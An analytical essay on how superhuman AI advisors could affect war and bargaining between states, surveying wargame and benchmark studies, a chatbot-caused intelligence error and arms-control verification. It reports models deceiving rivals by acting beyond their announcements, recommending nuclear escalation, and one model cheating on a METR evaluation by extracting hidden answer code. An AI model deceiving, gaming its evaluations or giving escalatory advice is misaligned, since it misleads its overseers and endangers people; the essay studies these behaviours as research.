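| | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action close to announcement | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action well beyond announcement | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action well short of announcement | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Forecast close to rival's action | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Average forecast error, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Games in which it reached limited nuclear use or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |

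Claude's deception was the most systematic. When it chose an action scored below 200, the action roughly matched its announcement 84 percent of the time. Between 200 and 500, the action went further than the announcement 70 percent of the time. In one game Claude announced that it would move nuclear weapons forward, then targeted the rival's major cities and demanded surrender. Its opponents could see the last five turns of announcements and actions, but Payne found that they failed to adapt. Unlike the claims of firmness in the firm-or-soft example, Claude's announcements were informative when little was at stake. This made its later announcements more misleading.

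The 50-point margin is wide for the lower end of the scale, where every conventional option, from a formal protest to all-out conventional war, falls between 3 and 100. If a model announced a protest but sent troops on border raids, its action would count as matching its announcement, so the table may understate deception early in a crisis. It may also overstate the accuracy of the forecasts.

### Forecasts that failed when they mattered most

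The models often predicted each other well but made some of their worst errors just before a deadline. Twelve of the games had a deadline, and GPT-5.2 won six of the eight it played, sometimes by a sudden nuclear escalation on or near the last turn. It was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four against the other models.

GPT-5.2's opponents had considered the possibility that it would escalate. In one game, Gemini reasoned that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but it predicted only another threat. In another, Claude was close to victory with two turns left, including the current one. It interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve, although it noted that desperation might change this. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

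Payne connects these failures to Jervis's work on misperception. When a model underestimated its rival, it was off by 135 to 179 points on average. GPT-5.2 expected rivals to be about 43 points less aggressive than they were, which Payne compares to wishful thinking before 1914. He also finds signs that GPT-5.2 projected its own habits onto others. When Claude went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control and did not consider in its reasoning that it might be deliberate. Projection could explain the optimistic forecasts without wishful thinking.

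Both kinds of error look correctable. A better advisor would have asked what a losing rival might do when it had no further turns to play. But Claude, which predicted its rivals most accurately, also reached the nuclear level in the largest share of its games. It won eight of its 12 games against the other models, partly by exploiting what it had learned about them.

The games between two copies of the same model come closest to the symmetric case, because the advisors are as evenly matched as possible. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on the fourth turn, and one had won by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Payne concludes that rivals who believe each other's threats may escalate faster, as the copies of Claude did, but the copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible. Each pair played only once, and in different scenarios,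 so it is unclear whether the model or the scenario made the difference.

### What the rules rewarded

At least one side reached limited nuclear use or a higher level of escalation in 95 percent of the games. Some of these choices were only threats against cities, which Payne ranks above limited use. Full nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents escalated two of GPT-5.2's lesser nuclear choices to full war. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

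These rates look high partly because Payne counts games, and most games had many turns. The models chose limited nuclear use or higher only 28 times before a game's final turn. Even if both sides had also done so on the final turn of every game, the total would be about 11 percent of roughly 650 choices.

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more drastic action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. There was no bargaining range, meaning no way to divide the prize that both sides preferred to fighting. A side that made a concession lost territory and got nothing in return. Payne finds it alarming that no model made one, but the models had been told to win and had little reason to concede.

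The briefing for the scenario in which Gemini chose nuclear war told both sides that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. In the scenarios about a rising power, Payne found preventive reasoning in every game and counts this as support for theories of shifting power. But Claude, in its reasoning, attributed the phrase "this opportunity may not come again" to its instructions, and a model repeating an argument it was given is weak evidence for the theory behind that argument.

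Payne had no human players in the same game, so nobody knows whether people would have done better under those rules.

### The same model in an adviser's chair

Experiments before Payne's also found that models escalate. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five older models run eight invented countries through a two-week crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five escalated, with no predictable pattern. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained with human feedback to give the answers people prefer. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

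Elbaum and Panter later tested whether users could change this behaviour, using a simplified version of Rivera's wargame and one small model. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score from 6.37 to 2.76, and its nuclear actions fell from about six over ten runs to none. Reducing the randomness of its answers lowered the score by up to 48 percent, while a 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered it by only 8 percent.

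Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results show that some of the aggression is easy to remove, but a lower escalation score does not necessarily mean better advice. An instruction to de-escalate would push the advice towards conciliation whether the rival was frightened or aggressive. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that their game does not measure whether countries achieved their other aims.

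*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) tested which facts affect a model's willingness to go to war. Chupilkin described five possible military interventions to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and varied seven facts about each, such as the chance of victory and the expected deaths. He ran each of the 640 resulting versions 100 times. The model played the country's leader and rated its willingness to invade from 0 to 100, with an average of about 35. High public support raised the rating by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by about 23. International condemnation lowered it by nearly 10, and expected deaths and economic damage had smaller effects.

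The weight the model gave to public support is worrying, because an advisor that reasoned this way could encourage a leader who wanted a popular war. The comparison with civilian deaths is less certain, because a wider gap between Chupilkin's "low" and "high" death figures might have had a larger effect. His low figure was up to 5,000 and his high figure was at least 10,000, while public support rose from 25 to 65 percent. Most of the other models he tried ranked the main factors in a similar order, but their average willingness to invade ranged from about 2 to 39.

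*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to an advisor's real job. It asked eight models to recommend actions to named countries in 151 scenarios, about half of them on how far to escalate a crisis, and put every question to each model five times. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent.

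The answers also varied when the same question was repeated. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader seeking approval might get it just by asking again, without rewording the question.

The advice also depended on which state the models were advising. They chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some states do threaten early nuclear use. They also have no human answers for comparison. Their multiple-choice format left out much of what diplomats do, such as sending private messages and making conditional offers. When they allowed "none of the above" in a small sample, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms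 control and each time proposed conditional cooperation.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent 2026) tested nine models in a much harsher scenario. Each advised a nuclear-armed state on the last turn of a board game, against an opponent that could not retaliate, and was told that the leadership expected it to win. GPT-5.2 recommended a nuclear launch in 93 to 100 percent of runs. In Jensen and colleagues' tests, the same model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of answers. A model can therefore appear cautious or aggressive depending on the rules, the stakes and the goals in its instructions.

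Language also affected the advice. When neither side was ahead in the game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. In a further test, telling it to reason in Japanese had a larger effect than asking the question in Japanese. Two governments could ask the same system the same question in their own languages and receive opposite advice. Five of the nine models showed no such language effect, because they recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language.

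### Winning a forecasting contest

AI systems look more impressive when they only have to predict events. According to reports in September 2026, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament, for the first time. This result is better evidence of skill than the earlier projections, which extrapolated that models would match superforecasters by 2027.

The winner of a forecasting tournament could still be poor at forecasting war. Suppose a tournament has 60 questions, three of them about whether fighting will break out, and scores each forecast by its squared error (lower is better). A machine that averages 0.10 on the other 57 questions and 0.30 on the three about war averages 0.11 overall. It beats a human who averages 0.12 on both kinds of question, even though the human is far better at forecasting war. A government judging a possible crisis advisor would need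 the advisor's scores on conflict questions alone, and a season may have too few of these to separate skill from luck.

Crises also differ from forecasting contests because the rival is trying to defeat the forecast. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 abandoned its pattern of restraint when its opponents were relying on it. An advisor's forecast may also change what its own government does, and so what the rival does next, whereas the answer to a public tournament question usually doesn't depend on what the forecaster says.

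### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a chatbot's error nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An intelligence report circulated within the American military had claimed that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

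According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which summarises CNN's account, an analyst at a special operations command entered information about the ship's manifest into a chatbot. The system combined public sources with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Officers treated it like any other report and prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, learned that AI had helped write it and found the mistake.

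The evidence for this is limited. CNN relied on unnamed sources, four of whom described the move to intercept the ship. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* notes that only two of them mentioned the armed boarding party. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon and the command in Hawaii that supplied the manifest information did not respond to CNN's questions. The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from a single source, and a boarding might have led to nothing worse than a diplomatic protest.

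If the account is right, the second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Suppose officers board a ship only if they are at least 80 percent sure of its cargo, and standard reports are right 90 percent of the time. If chatbot-drafted reports look the same but are right only 60 percent of the time, officers will act on evidence they would otherwise have rejected. Officials familiar with these systems said the government had no single standard for checking the systems' output.

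A superhuman advisor in Washington might have caught the error by checking the claim against the original intelligence. It would have had more trouble if it had seen only the finished report, or if other offices had copied the claim into their own reports, which could look like independent confirmation. China could have found out what was on the ship, but when it saw armed Americans boarding the ship, neither it nor an advisor in Beijing would have had any way of knowing that a chatbot's mistake had sent them. In Payne's games, too, only the side that had an accident knew it was accidental.

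The case shows that an AI system can influence a military decision without giving advice about it. It does not show that AI makes false reports about weapons more common. Human analysts also produced them, most famously before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and nobody has published a comparison of error rates.

### From fallible systems to superhuman ones

Some of these failures should become rarer as systems improve. An advisor does not meet the definition of superhuman if it misreads a cargo manifest, changes its answer when someone repeats the question, or overlooks how a deadline will affect a losing rival. These errors are better evidence about the years before superhuman advisors exist, when governments may trust weaker systems too much.

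Greater ability would not necessarily change behaviour that comes from a system's instructions. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch when its instructions set winning as the goal and made a launch free of risk. A more capable system given the same task might reach the same answer faster. Claude, the best forecaster in Payne's games, also used its skill to gain ground. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the thought experiment assumes that each advisor is loyal to a government that wants to win.

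The experiments don't show a clear trend as models improve. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models in which stronger reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested models in a game about sovereignty over Greenland. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 was the least escalatory, but it became slightly more coercive when the scenario presented a live opportunity to gain territory. The two studies used different tasks, and neither tested the strongest models available by late 2026.

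None of the experiments described here measures how often two rivals find a settlement that both prefer to war. A better test would give two models a dispute in which war destroys part of the prize, so that some settlements leave both sides better off than war would. The experimenter could vary what each side knows about the other and whether the sides can commit to keeping their promises, and repeat the games with each new generation of models. If more capable pairs settled more often when missing information was the only obstacle, but kept fighting when they could not commit to their promises, that would support extending the bargaining theory to superhuman advisors.

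## What if neither side knows how good the other's advisor is?

Two rivals could have equally good advisors without either government knowing it. Each would have to guess how much the other can foresee, and it could guess wrong even if its own advisor judged everything else correctly. Equality would reassure them only if each government knew that the advisors were equal, knew that the other government knew it too, and knew that the other side's leaders acted on their advisor's advice.

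### Calling a bluff

Suppose B can pretend to be willing to fight. B gains 25 if A believes the bluff and loses 40 if A sees through it, because B must then either back down in public or fight a war it did not want. B gains on average from bluffing only if the chance that A sees through it is below about 38 percent. If B thinks A's advisor catches one bluff in five, it expects to gain 12, so it bluffs. But if the advisor actually catches nine in ten, bluffing loses B 33.5 on average.

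B also has to judge whether A's leader listens to his advisor. If he acts on its reports only a third of the time, an advisor that catches 90 percent of bluffs stops only 30 percent of them, and bluffing becomes worthwhile again. How often a leader listens can be hard to judge from outside. In February 2026, someone predicting American policy from what the intelligence agencies expected would have had good reason to expect no war with Iran.

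A can also misjudge a threat even if it knows exactly how good both advisors are. Suppose A's advisor correctly identifies 90 percent of bluffs and 90 percent of real threats, and it reports that B's latest threat is a bluff. How much A should trust the report depends on how often B bluffs, which depends on what B thinks of A's advisor. If B knows the advisor is good, perhaps only 5 percent of its threats are bluffs, and the chance that this threat is a bluff is only 32 percent. If B thinks the advisor is poor and half its threats are bluffs, the chance is 90 percent.

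Suppose B knows A's advisor is good, but A thinks B doesn't know. A will be 90 percent sure it is calling a bluff, when in fact there is a 68 percent chance that the threat is real. Even if A's advisor gave even odds to B knowing and not knowing, it would put the chance of a bluff at 77 percent. B would bluff more often if it saw A giving way, so these figures might not hold over several crises. But one crisis could be enough to start a war.

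### Fear of a cleverer rival

A government that overrates its rival's advisor may reject a good settlement. Suppose an offer from B looks worth 60 to A, and war is worth 50. A suspects that B's advisor has found a hidden catch that would reduce the settlement's value to 20. If A thinks the chance of this is above 25 percent, it should refuse. The more highly A rates B's advisor, the more likely it is to suspect a catch in a generous offer. If A's own advisor is just as good, that advisor would probably have found the catch, but this reassures A only if A knows how good its advisor is compared with B's.

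Overrating a rival's advisor can also push a state to attack first. In the earlier example of preventive war, A attacked if it thought there was more than about a 10 percent chance that its relative power would collapse. Suppose the real chance that B's advisor will cause such a collapse is 3 percent, but exaggerated reports convince A that it is 15 percent. A then starts a war that an accurate estimate would have prevented.

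In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz expects people to misjudge AI in both directions. They overestimate a technology during early "hype periods" and may underestimate it during later "trust gaps". He is describing systems people use themselves, but governments could make the same mistakes about a rival's system, with less opportunity to correct them. *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national security practitioners, is based on a similar premise, that leaders' beliefs about AI matter as much as what it can do.

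### When a mistake looks deliberate

An advisor's reputation for skill can make its mistakes more dangerous, because a rival is more likely to think they were deliberate. Suppose B's patrol boats cross a line that both sides have respected. Beforehand, A saw a 10 percent chance that B wanted to provoke it, in which case the boats would certainly cross. Otherwise they would cross only by mistake. If A thinks B's planners would make such a mistake 20 percent of the time, it should now see a 36 percent chance that B meant to cross. If A thinks a superhuman advisor plans the patrols and would make that mistake only 1 percent of the time, it should see a 92 percent chance.

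People may also forgive machines less readily than people. For *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg ran two survey experiments with American national security experts. The experts thought retaliation was more justified when an accident that killed American troops involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than when it involved only human operators. They were also less willing to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when humans had, so distrust of AI can restrain a government as well as provoke it. The accident involved a weapon, though, and people might react differently to bad advice like the chatbot's error about the Chinese ship, since a rival usually can't see such mistakes.

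### Measuring a system from outside

During the missile gap, American analysts could at least search for launch sites. An advisor is software, which a government can copy, improve or keep secret. Satellite pictures of data centres would not show how well it reasons.

Even testers with a company's cooperation struggle to measure a model's skill. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by the hours a skilled human would need. OpenAI gave METR access to the model and to the raw reasoning it produced before answering. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and the estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating.

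| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It relied partly on other test results from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. A rival government would have neither METR's access nor OpenAI's other results. It would also have to decide which figure mattered, because a state has to worry about what its rival's system can do by any means, including those a test may disqualify as cheating.

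A model's score also depends on the software around it and its setting for reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a newer OpenAI model's scores on unfamiliar puzzle games, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. With ARC Prize's standard software, which carried forward only the notes Astra saved, the model scored from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, depending on the reasoning effort setting. It scored 99.9 percent with software that preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long sessions.

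ARC Prize reports the score from the standard software so that models can be compared under the same conditions, and the other score to show what a model can do with features its maker designed for it. A government facing a rival's advisor would want the second kind of score, but it might not know what tools and data the rival had added.

Developers can underrate their own systems too. OpenAI was confused by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on the same puzzles, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how it raised them. Published results can also mislead outsiders. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two scores came from different test software.

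These tests measure programming and puzzle-solving. Strategic advice would be harder to assess because crises are rare and a government's blunder might mean only that its leader ignored good advice. A government may also want to keep its advisor's abilities secret. Proving that the advisor can read a rival's plans may discourage bluffing, but it also shows the rival what to hide better.

### Two sides that both expect an edge

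Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses the bargaining model to argue that this difficulty of measurement can lead to war. He is writing about a war between humanity and AI systems with their own goals, so only part of his argument applies to rival states. He notes that nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. There would be no earlier wars like it to learn from, people understand little about how AI systems reach their decisions, and the systems may behave unexpectedly in new situations. These problems could also arise in the first crisis between two states with superhuman advisors. He also notes that nobody knows how weapons made to harm people would work against machines, but that problem has no obvious parallel between states.

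When a war's outcome is hard to predict, the two sides don't necessarily disagree about it, because they might be equally unsure. Goldstein addresses this objection, replying that humans and AI systems may analyse evidence differently, that humans tend to be overconfident, and that bluffing works better when nobody has a reliable estimate to compare it with. Two human governments with similar advisors would analyse evidence in much the same way, but they could still be overconfident and bluff.

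In the first 100-point example, A's real chance of winning was 0.6 and B's was 0.4. Suppose a clearly better advisor would raise a state's chance by 0.15, and each government wrongly believes it has one. A then estimates its chance at 0.75 and B estimates its own at 0.55. These add up to 1.3, above the limit of 1.2, so no settlement can satisfy both governments, even if they agree about every tank and aircraft.

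### What experts did when they did not know

Two exercises give some evidence of how people react to doubts about a rival's AI, though neither tested a real AI system. For *Algorithmic Stability*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two crisis games in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They made decisions for Green State, whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. Purple's moves were scripted and became more violent over three rounds.

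CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups. Both received the same briefing, except that one group learned what AI capabilities Purple had and the other learned only that Purple had some. The imagined AI was machine learning spread through a military network of sensors, communications, decision aids and weapons, rather than a superhuman advisor.

The groups did not differ significantly in how they first responded to the crisis, which parts of Purple's network they attacked, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. But in the third round, after Purple had carried out heavy conventional strikes, players who knew about Purple's AI preferred limited strikes in return, while those who didn't preferred a stronger conventional attack, partly to make up for what they did not know. In the first round, 60 percent of the uninformed group's choices were of medium severity, compared with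 36 percent of the informed group's, which CSIS interprets as a way of testing the rival.

This is weak evidence that doubt about AI leads to escalation. The players discussed the crisis in groups, so their answers were not independent. The difference in the third round was also the only statistically significant result among the six comparisons CSIS describes. If knowledge of the rival's AI had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one such result at the usual threshold would still be about 26 percent. The similarities between the groups prove little either, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. CSIS concludes that AI is not inherently escalatory, but Purple had AI in both versions, so the games could not test that.

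*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop in which technology and regional experts discussed a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The organisers offered them an imaginary AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. The experts wanted to know how it worked and to compare its advice with that of the people in the room before trusting it, which might have slowed their decisions. One expert likened it to having Henry Kissinger at the table, which suggests that some officials might hesitate to contradict it.

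The Carnegie Endowment workshop also included a scenario in which China had put an AI system deep into its decision-making and removed human control, perhaps to show that it was committed to escalating. The experts struggled to interpret China's intentions because they couldn't tell whether a person or a machine had chosen each move. Chivvis and Kavanagh think American leaders would tend to treat a risky move by such a system as deliberate, even if a malfunction caused it. The workshop had no comparison group, so it is better for identifying problems than for estimating how common they would be.

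The National Interest's *How AI Will Impact Deterrence* describes a hypothetical case in which an American AI system mistakes a Chinese military exercise for the start of an invasion and recommends sending aircraft carriers. China's leaders see the carriers but do not know whether the exercise prompted the move or how much the AI influenced it.

### Rivals with similar models

Some of these doubts would shrink if both governments used the same model, or two built in much the same way. Each could use its own advisor to judge how good its rival's was, and ask it what the rival's would probably recommend. The answer would still be uncertain, because the rival's copy would have different secrets and instructions. Even the language of a question changed some models' advice in Touchent's tests. Each government would also have to guess whether the rival's leader would follow the recommendation.

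Similar models would also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each advisor has a 10 percent chance of overlooking a danger. If peace requires only one government to notice it, two advisors with independent errors would both miss it 1 percent of the time, but identical advisors would both miss it 10 percent of the time. Identical advisors are safer if peace requires both governments to notice, because the chance of failure is still 10 percent, compared with 19 percent for independent advisors.

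A shared error can even make the two governments disagree. If the model is biased toward its users and adds 0.15 to their government's chance of winning, A gets an estimate of 0.75 and B gets 0.55, which again leaves no possible settlement. Deception would also be easier, because B could test decoys and false messages on its own copy until one worked, then use it against A.

### Corrupting the rival's data

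If B corrupts the data that A's advisor relies on, two equally capable systems may give advice of very different quality, and only B will know. The CSIS players who knew about Purple's AI discussed ways to confuse the systems that help its leaders understand a crisis, hoping to gain an advantage without causing further escalation. Some players in the other group worried that attacking Purple's communications would leave its algorithms with outdated information and make their advice worse.

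An attacker could also mislead the public instead of the advisor. One possibility in the Taiwan workshop was a fake video of the island's president under arrest. Even if an American advisor recognised it as false, public anger might already have left the American president little room to compromise. Horowitz adds that third parties as well as rivals might hack or deceive an AI early-warning system, so a government that found false data might blame the wrong country.

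The possibility of tampering makes good news less reassuring. Suppose that in a crisis, A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B is preparing to attack. A's advisor, whose reports are right 95 percent of the time, says that no attack is coming, which lowers A's estimate to about 2 percent. But if A thinks an attacker would be 20 percent likely to have corrupted the data to produce a reassuring report, the estimate falls only to about 10 percent. In one of the earlier nuclear examples, attacking first seemed less harmful than waiting once the chance of an enemy strike was above 4 percent. A might therefore attack even though B had never touched A's data.

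B might also have tampered for a defensive reason, such as hiding a weakness. If A discovered the tampering in a crisis, it might stop believing accurate reports that B did not intend to attack, because it could not easily tell which data B had changed.

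## Could the advisors help rivals prove facts and keep promises?

The advisors discussed so far only study the rival and advise their own government. They might also help that government prove facts about itself and bind itself to an agreement, which could prevent some wars that better analysis cannot.

### Promises that depend on each other

In the arms race with prisoner's dilemma payoffs, both states arm and get 4, though each would get 10 if both showed restraint. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described how players can avoid this outcome if they act through computer programs that can read each other's code. Each state submits a program that shows restraint if the other program is identical and arms if it is not. If one state switched to a program that arms, the other's program would arm too and the first state would get only 4, so both keep the original program and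 get 10.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends this idea to hidden facts. Each side's program determines what that side reveals and does, and both can depend on the other side's program. The paper proves that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could get if the other side set out to punish it. Those outcomes include ones in which neither side wastes anything on war.

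They illustrate the problem with a country whose army has a weak point, and the first 100-point example can be adapted to fit. In that example, B gambled that A was weak and offered 50, which a strong A refuses because war is worth 70 to it. A strong A could prove its strength by letting B's inspectors see its army, but they would also learn which of two fuel depots the army depends on. B will not attack a depot without knowing this, because it would lose more by hitting the wrong one than it would gain by hitting the right one. Once B knew which depot to hit, it would attack, and A would lose 25. Even if B offered 70 after the inspection, A would end up with 45, less than the 70 it expects from war. So a strong A keeps the inspectors out, and the two sides fight.

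Conditional disclosure removes this obstacle. A's program opens the army to inspection only if B's program commits B to leave the depot alone and to offer A 75 if the army is strong. A strong A then gets 75 instead of 70, and B gets 25 instead of the 10 it would get from war. B still settles with a weak A for 50. The result assumes that states cannot fake facts, although they can hide them, so a weak A cannot pass for strong.

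If each program waits for the other to go first, neither will disclose anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by having the programs cooperate unconditionally a small part of the time. This stops them from checking each other endlessly but leaves them slightly vulnerable to cheating. If the programs do this 1 percent of the time and a state's highest possible payoff is 100, their theorem limits the average gain from cheating to about 2.

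DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor current AI systems have the transparency this requires. B would have to know that the program A reveals is the one that controls A's actions. A's code might also contain the secrets A wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both systems in a secure box, where the copies could read each other's code but report only their decisions. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to pass on anything else. Rival states would still have to agree on who builds the box, and each would suspect the other of tampering with the hardware. Systems trained separately by different developers might also fail to understand each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) likewise warns that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical.

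Even perfectly credible commitments could cause a war. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni describes two AI systems that bind themselves to incompatible demands and then carry out whatever they planned to do if bargaining failed. If A's system in the 100-point example commits to accepting no less than 65, and B's to no less than 45, the demands total 110 and the two sides fight, although either demand alone falls within the bargaining range. A loyal advisor might hurry to make such a commitment, hoping that the other side would then have to give way. DiGiovanni's systems can avoid fighting by making their demands conditional, but they may commit before they know what the other has done.

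### Proving one fact about a warhead

Nuclear disarmament requires a state to prove one fact while hiding others. If A agrees to dismantle 100 warheads, B will want to know that they aren't dummies. But a measurement good enough to show this could also reveal how A builds its bombs, which neither A nor most other governments would want.

One solution is to have a computer take the measurement and show the inspector only a green or red light, but each side would then have to trust the computer. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed using equipment that never records the secret. Cryptographers call a proof "zero-knowledge" if it shows that a claim is true and reveals nothing else.

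The inspector first needs a genuine warhead for comparison, perhaps one chosen at random from a deployed missile. A machine fires neutrons through this warhead and through the one A wants to dismantle, and detectors on the far side count how many get through at each point. Before the test, A secretly loads the detectors with counts that cancel out the pattern of a real warhead.

Suppose 30, 70 and 50 neutrons would pass through a real warhead at three points. A loads the detectors with 70, 30 and 50, so a real warhead brings every total to 100 and the inspector sees a blank picture. A dummy that lets through 30, 90 and 50 would produce totals of 100, 120 and 100, and the inspector would see that something was wrong. (In practice the counts vary randomly, and the protocol has to make sure that this variation reveals nothing either.)

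A could try to cheat by loading one set of detectors to match the dummy, so the inspector decides at random which set goes behind which object. The doctored set then has an even chance of ending up behind the genuine warhead, which would expose the fraud. After five independent rounds, A would have about a 3 percent chance of escaping detection. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues demonstrated the method in 2016, using arrangements of metal cubes in place of warheads.

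This test shows that two objects match, so it is only as good as the evidence that the first one was a real warhead. It also cannot detect warheads that A has hidden somewhere else. A superhuman advisor might help by designing similar tests for other facts, such as how many missiles are in a storage site or what kind of AI system a data centre is training. It could do much less to prove resolve, which is not a physical object that a detector can measure.

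### A mediator both sides can inspect

Rivals could also give their secrets to a third AI system, which would act as a mediator and report only what is needed for a settlement. Suppose the mediator asks each side for the least it would accept and splits the remainder equally. A needs at least 50, a firm B needs 35 and a soft B needs 10. If both sides tell the truth, a firm B gets 42.5 and a soft B gets 30. A soft B would gain 12.5 by claiming to be firm, so the mediator cannot take its word. If A claims to need 60 and a firm B claims to need 45, the mediator will find no possible settlement, although there are many. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which shows that bargaining between parties with private information cannot always avoid such failures.

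The mediator would do better if it could check the claims. It could read military files and budgets that neither side would show the other, then delete its copies. A government that refused would look as if it had something to hide, so both might feel pressure to open their files. But the files might not show whether a leader would fight if he had not yet decided. A might also reject an equal split. If it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B is soft, it expects 74 from its own take-it-or-leave-it offer and only 65 from the mediator.

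In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), Kydd concludes that a government will believe a mediator's advice to hold back only if the mediator is on its side. In the firm-or-soft example, A avoids war by offering 35, whether B is firm or soft. A neutral mediator that cares only about peace will therefore always tell A that B is firm, and A will learn nothing from it. A mediator that wants A to do well has a reason to tell A when B is soft, because A could then keep 90 instead of 65. A should therefore believe this mediator when it reports that B is firm.

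The end of the Kosovo war fits this argument. In June 1999 the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević accepted NATO's terms after Russia's envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, and the president of Finland presented them to him. Russia had opposed the bombing, so its advice to accept was probably more persuasive than a neutral country's would have been. But after ten weeks of bombing, Milošević also had other reasons to give way.

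An AI mediator might escape Kydd's problem if its developers trained it to report the truth whether or not this kept the peace. It would then be neutral with no reason to exaggerate. But both governments would have to believe it had this aim. METR has had difficulty measuring a model's skill even with its developer's help, which suggests that measuring a model's honesty would be harder. Letting both sides inspect the mediator might help reassure them, but it would also let each side practise deceiving a copy of it.

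### Inspections that reveal too much

Rivals may need inspections for years after they reach an agreement. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that states seldom agree to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons because inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating without making the inspected state easier to attack. Often no level of inspection does both. The paper finds this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the arms competition between the world wars and the Cold War, three cases that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

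Iraq had some reason for its suspicion. American and British forces bombed Iraqi security and military sites in December 1998, and the press reported soon afterwards that American intelligence had used the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. So even a state with no banned weapons may want to keep inspectors away from the places where its leaders sleep.

Suppose an arms agreement would save B 10, and that B could gain 20 by cheating undetected but would lose 30 if caught. Inspections that would catch cheating more than 40 percent of the time deter it. If inspections that thorough also expose bases and command posts, and B expects to lose 12 from the exposure, B will refuse the agreement even though it does not intend to cheat.

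Better advisors could reduce B's loss from inspections to 6 if they needed fewer visits to find the same violations, and B would then accept. But A's advisor could also learn more about B's defences from each visit. If that doubled the loss to 12, B would refuse again. Superhuman analysis therefore makes arms control easier only if it helps detect cheating more than it helps plan an attack.

Zero-knowledge methods look more promising because they limit what the inspector learns. An AI monitor that saw everything but could report only "compliant" or "not compliant" would serve the same purpose if A trusted its sensors and B trusted it not to leak. For some violations, though, A would need more detail. If the monitor reported that B was cheating, A would want to know how and where before deciding what to do, and the answer might include the information B was afraid to reveal.

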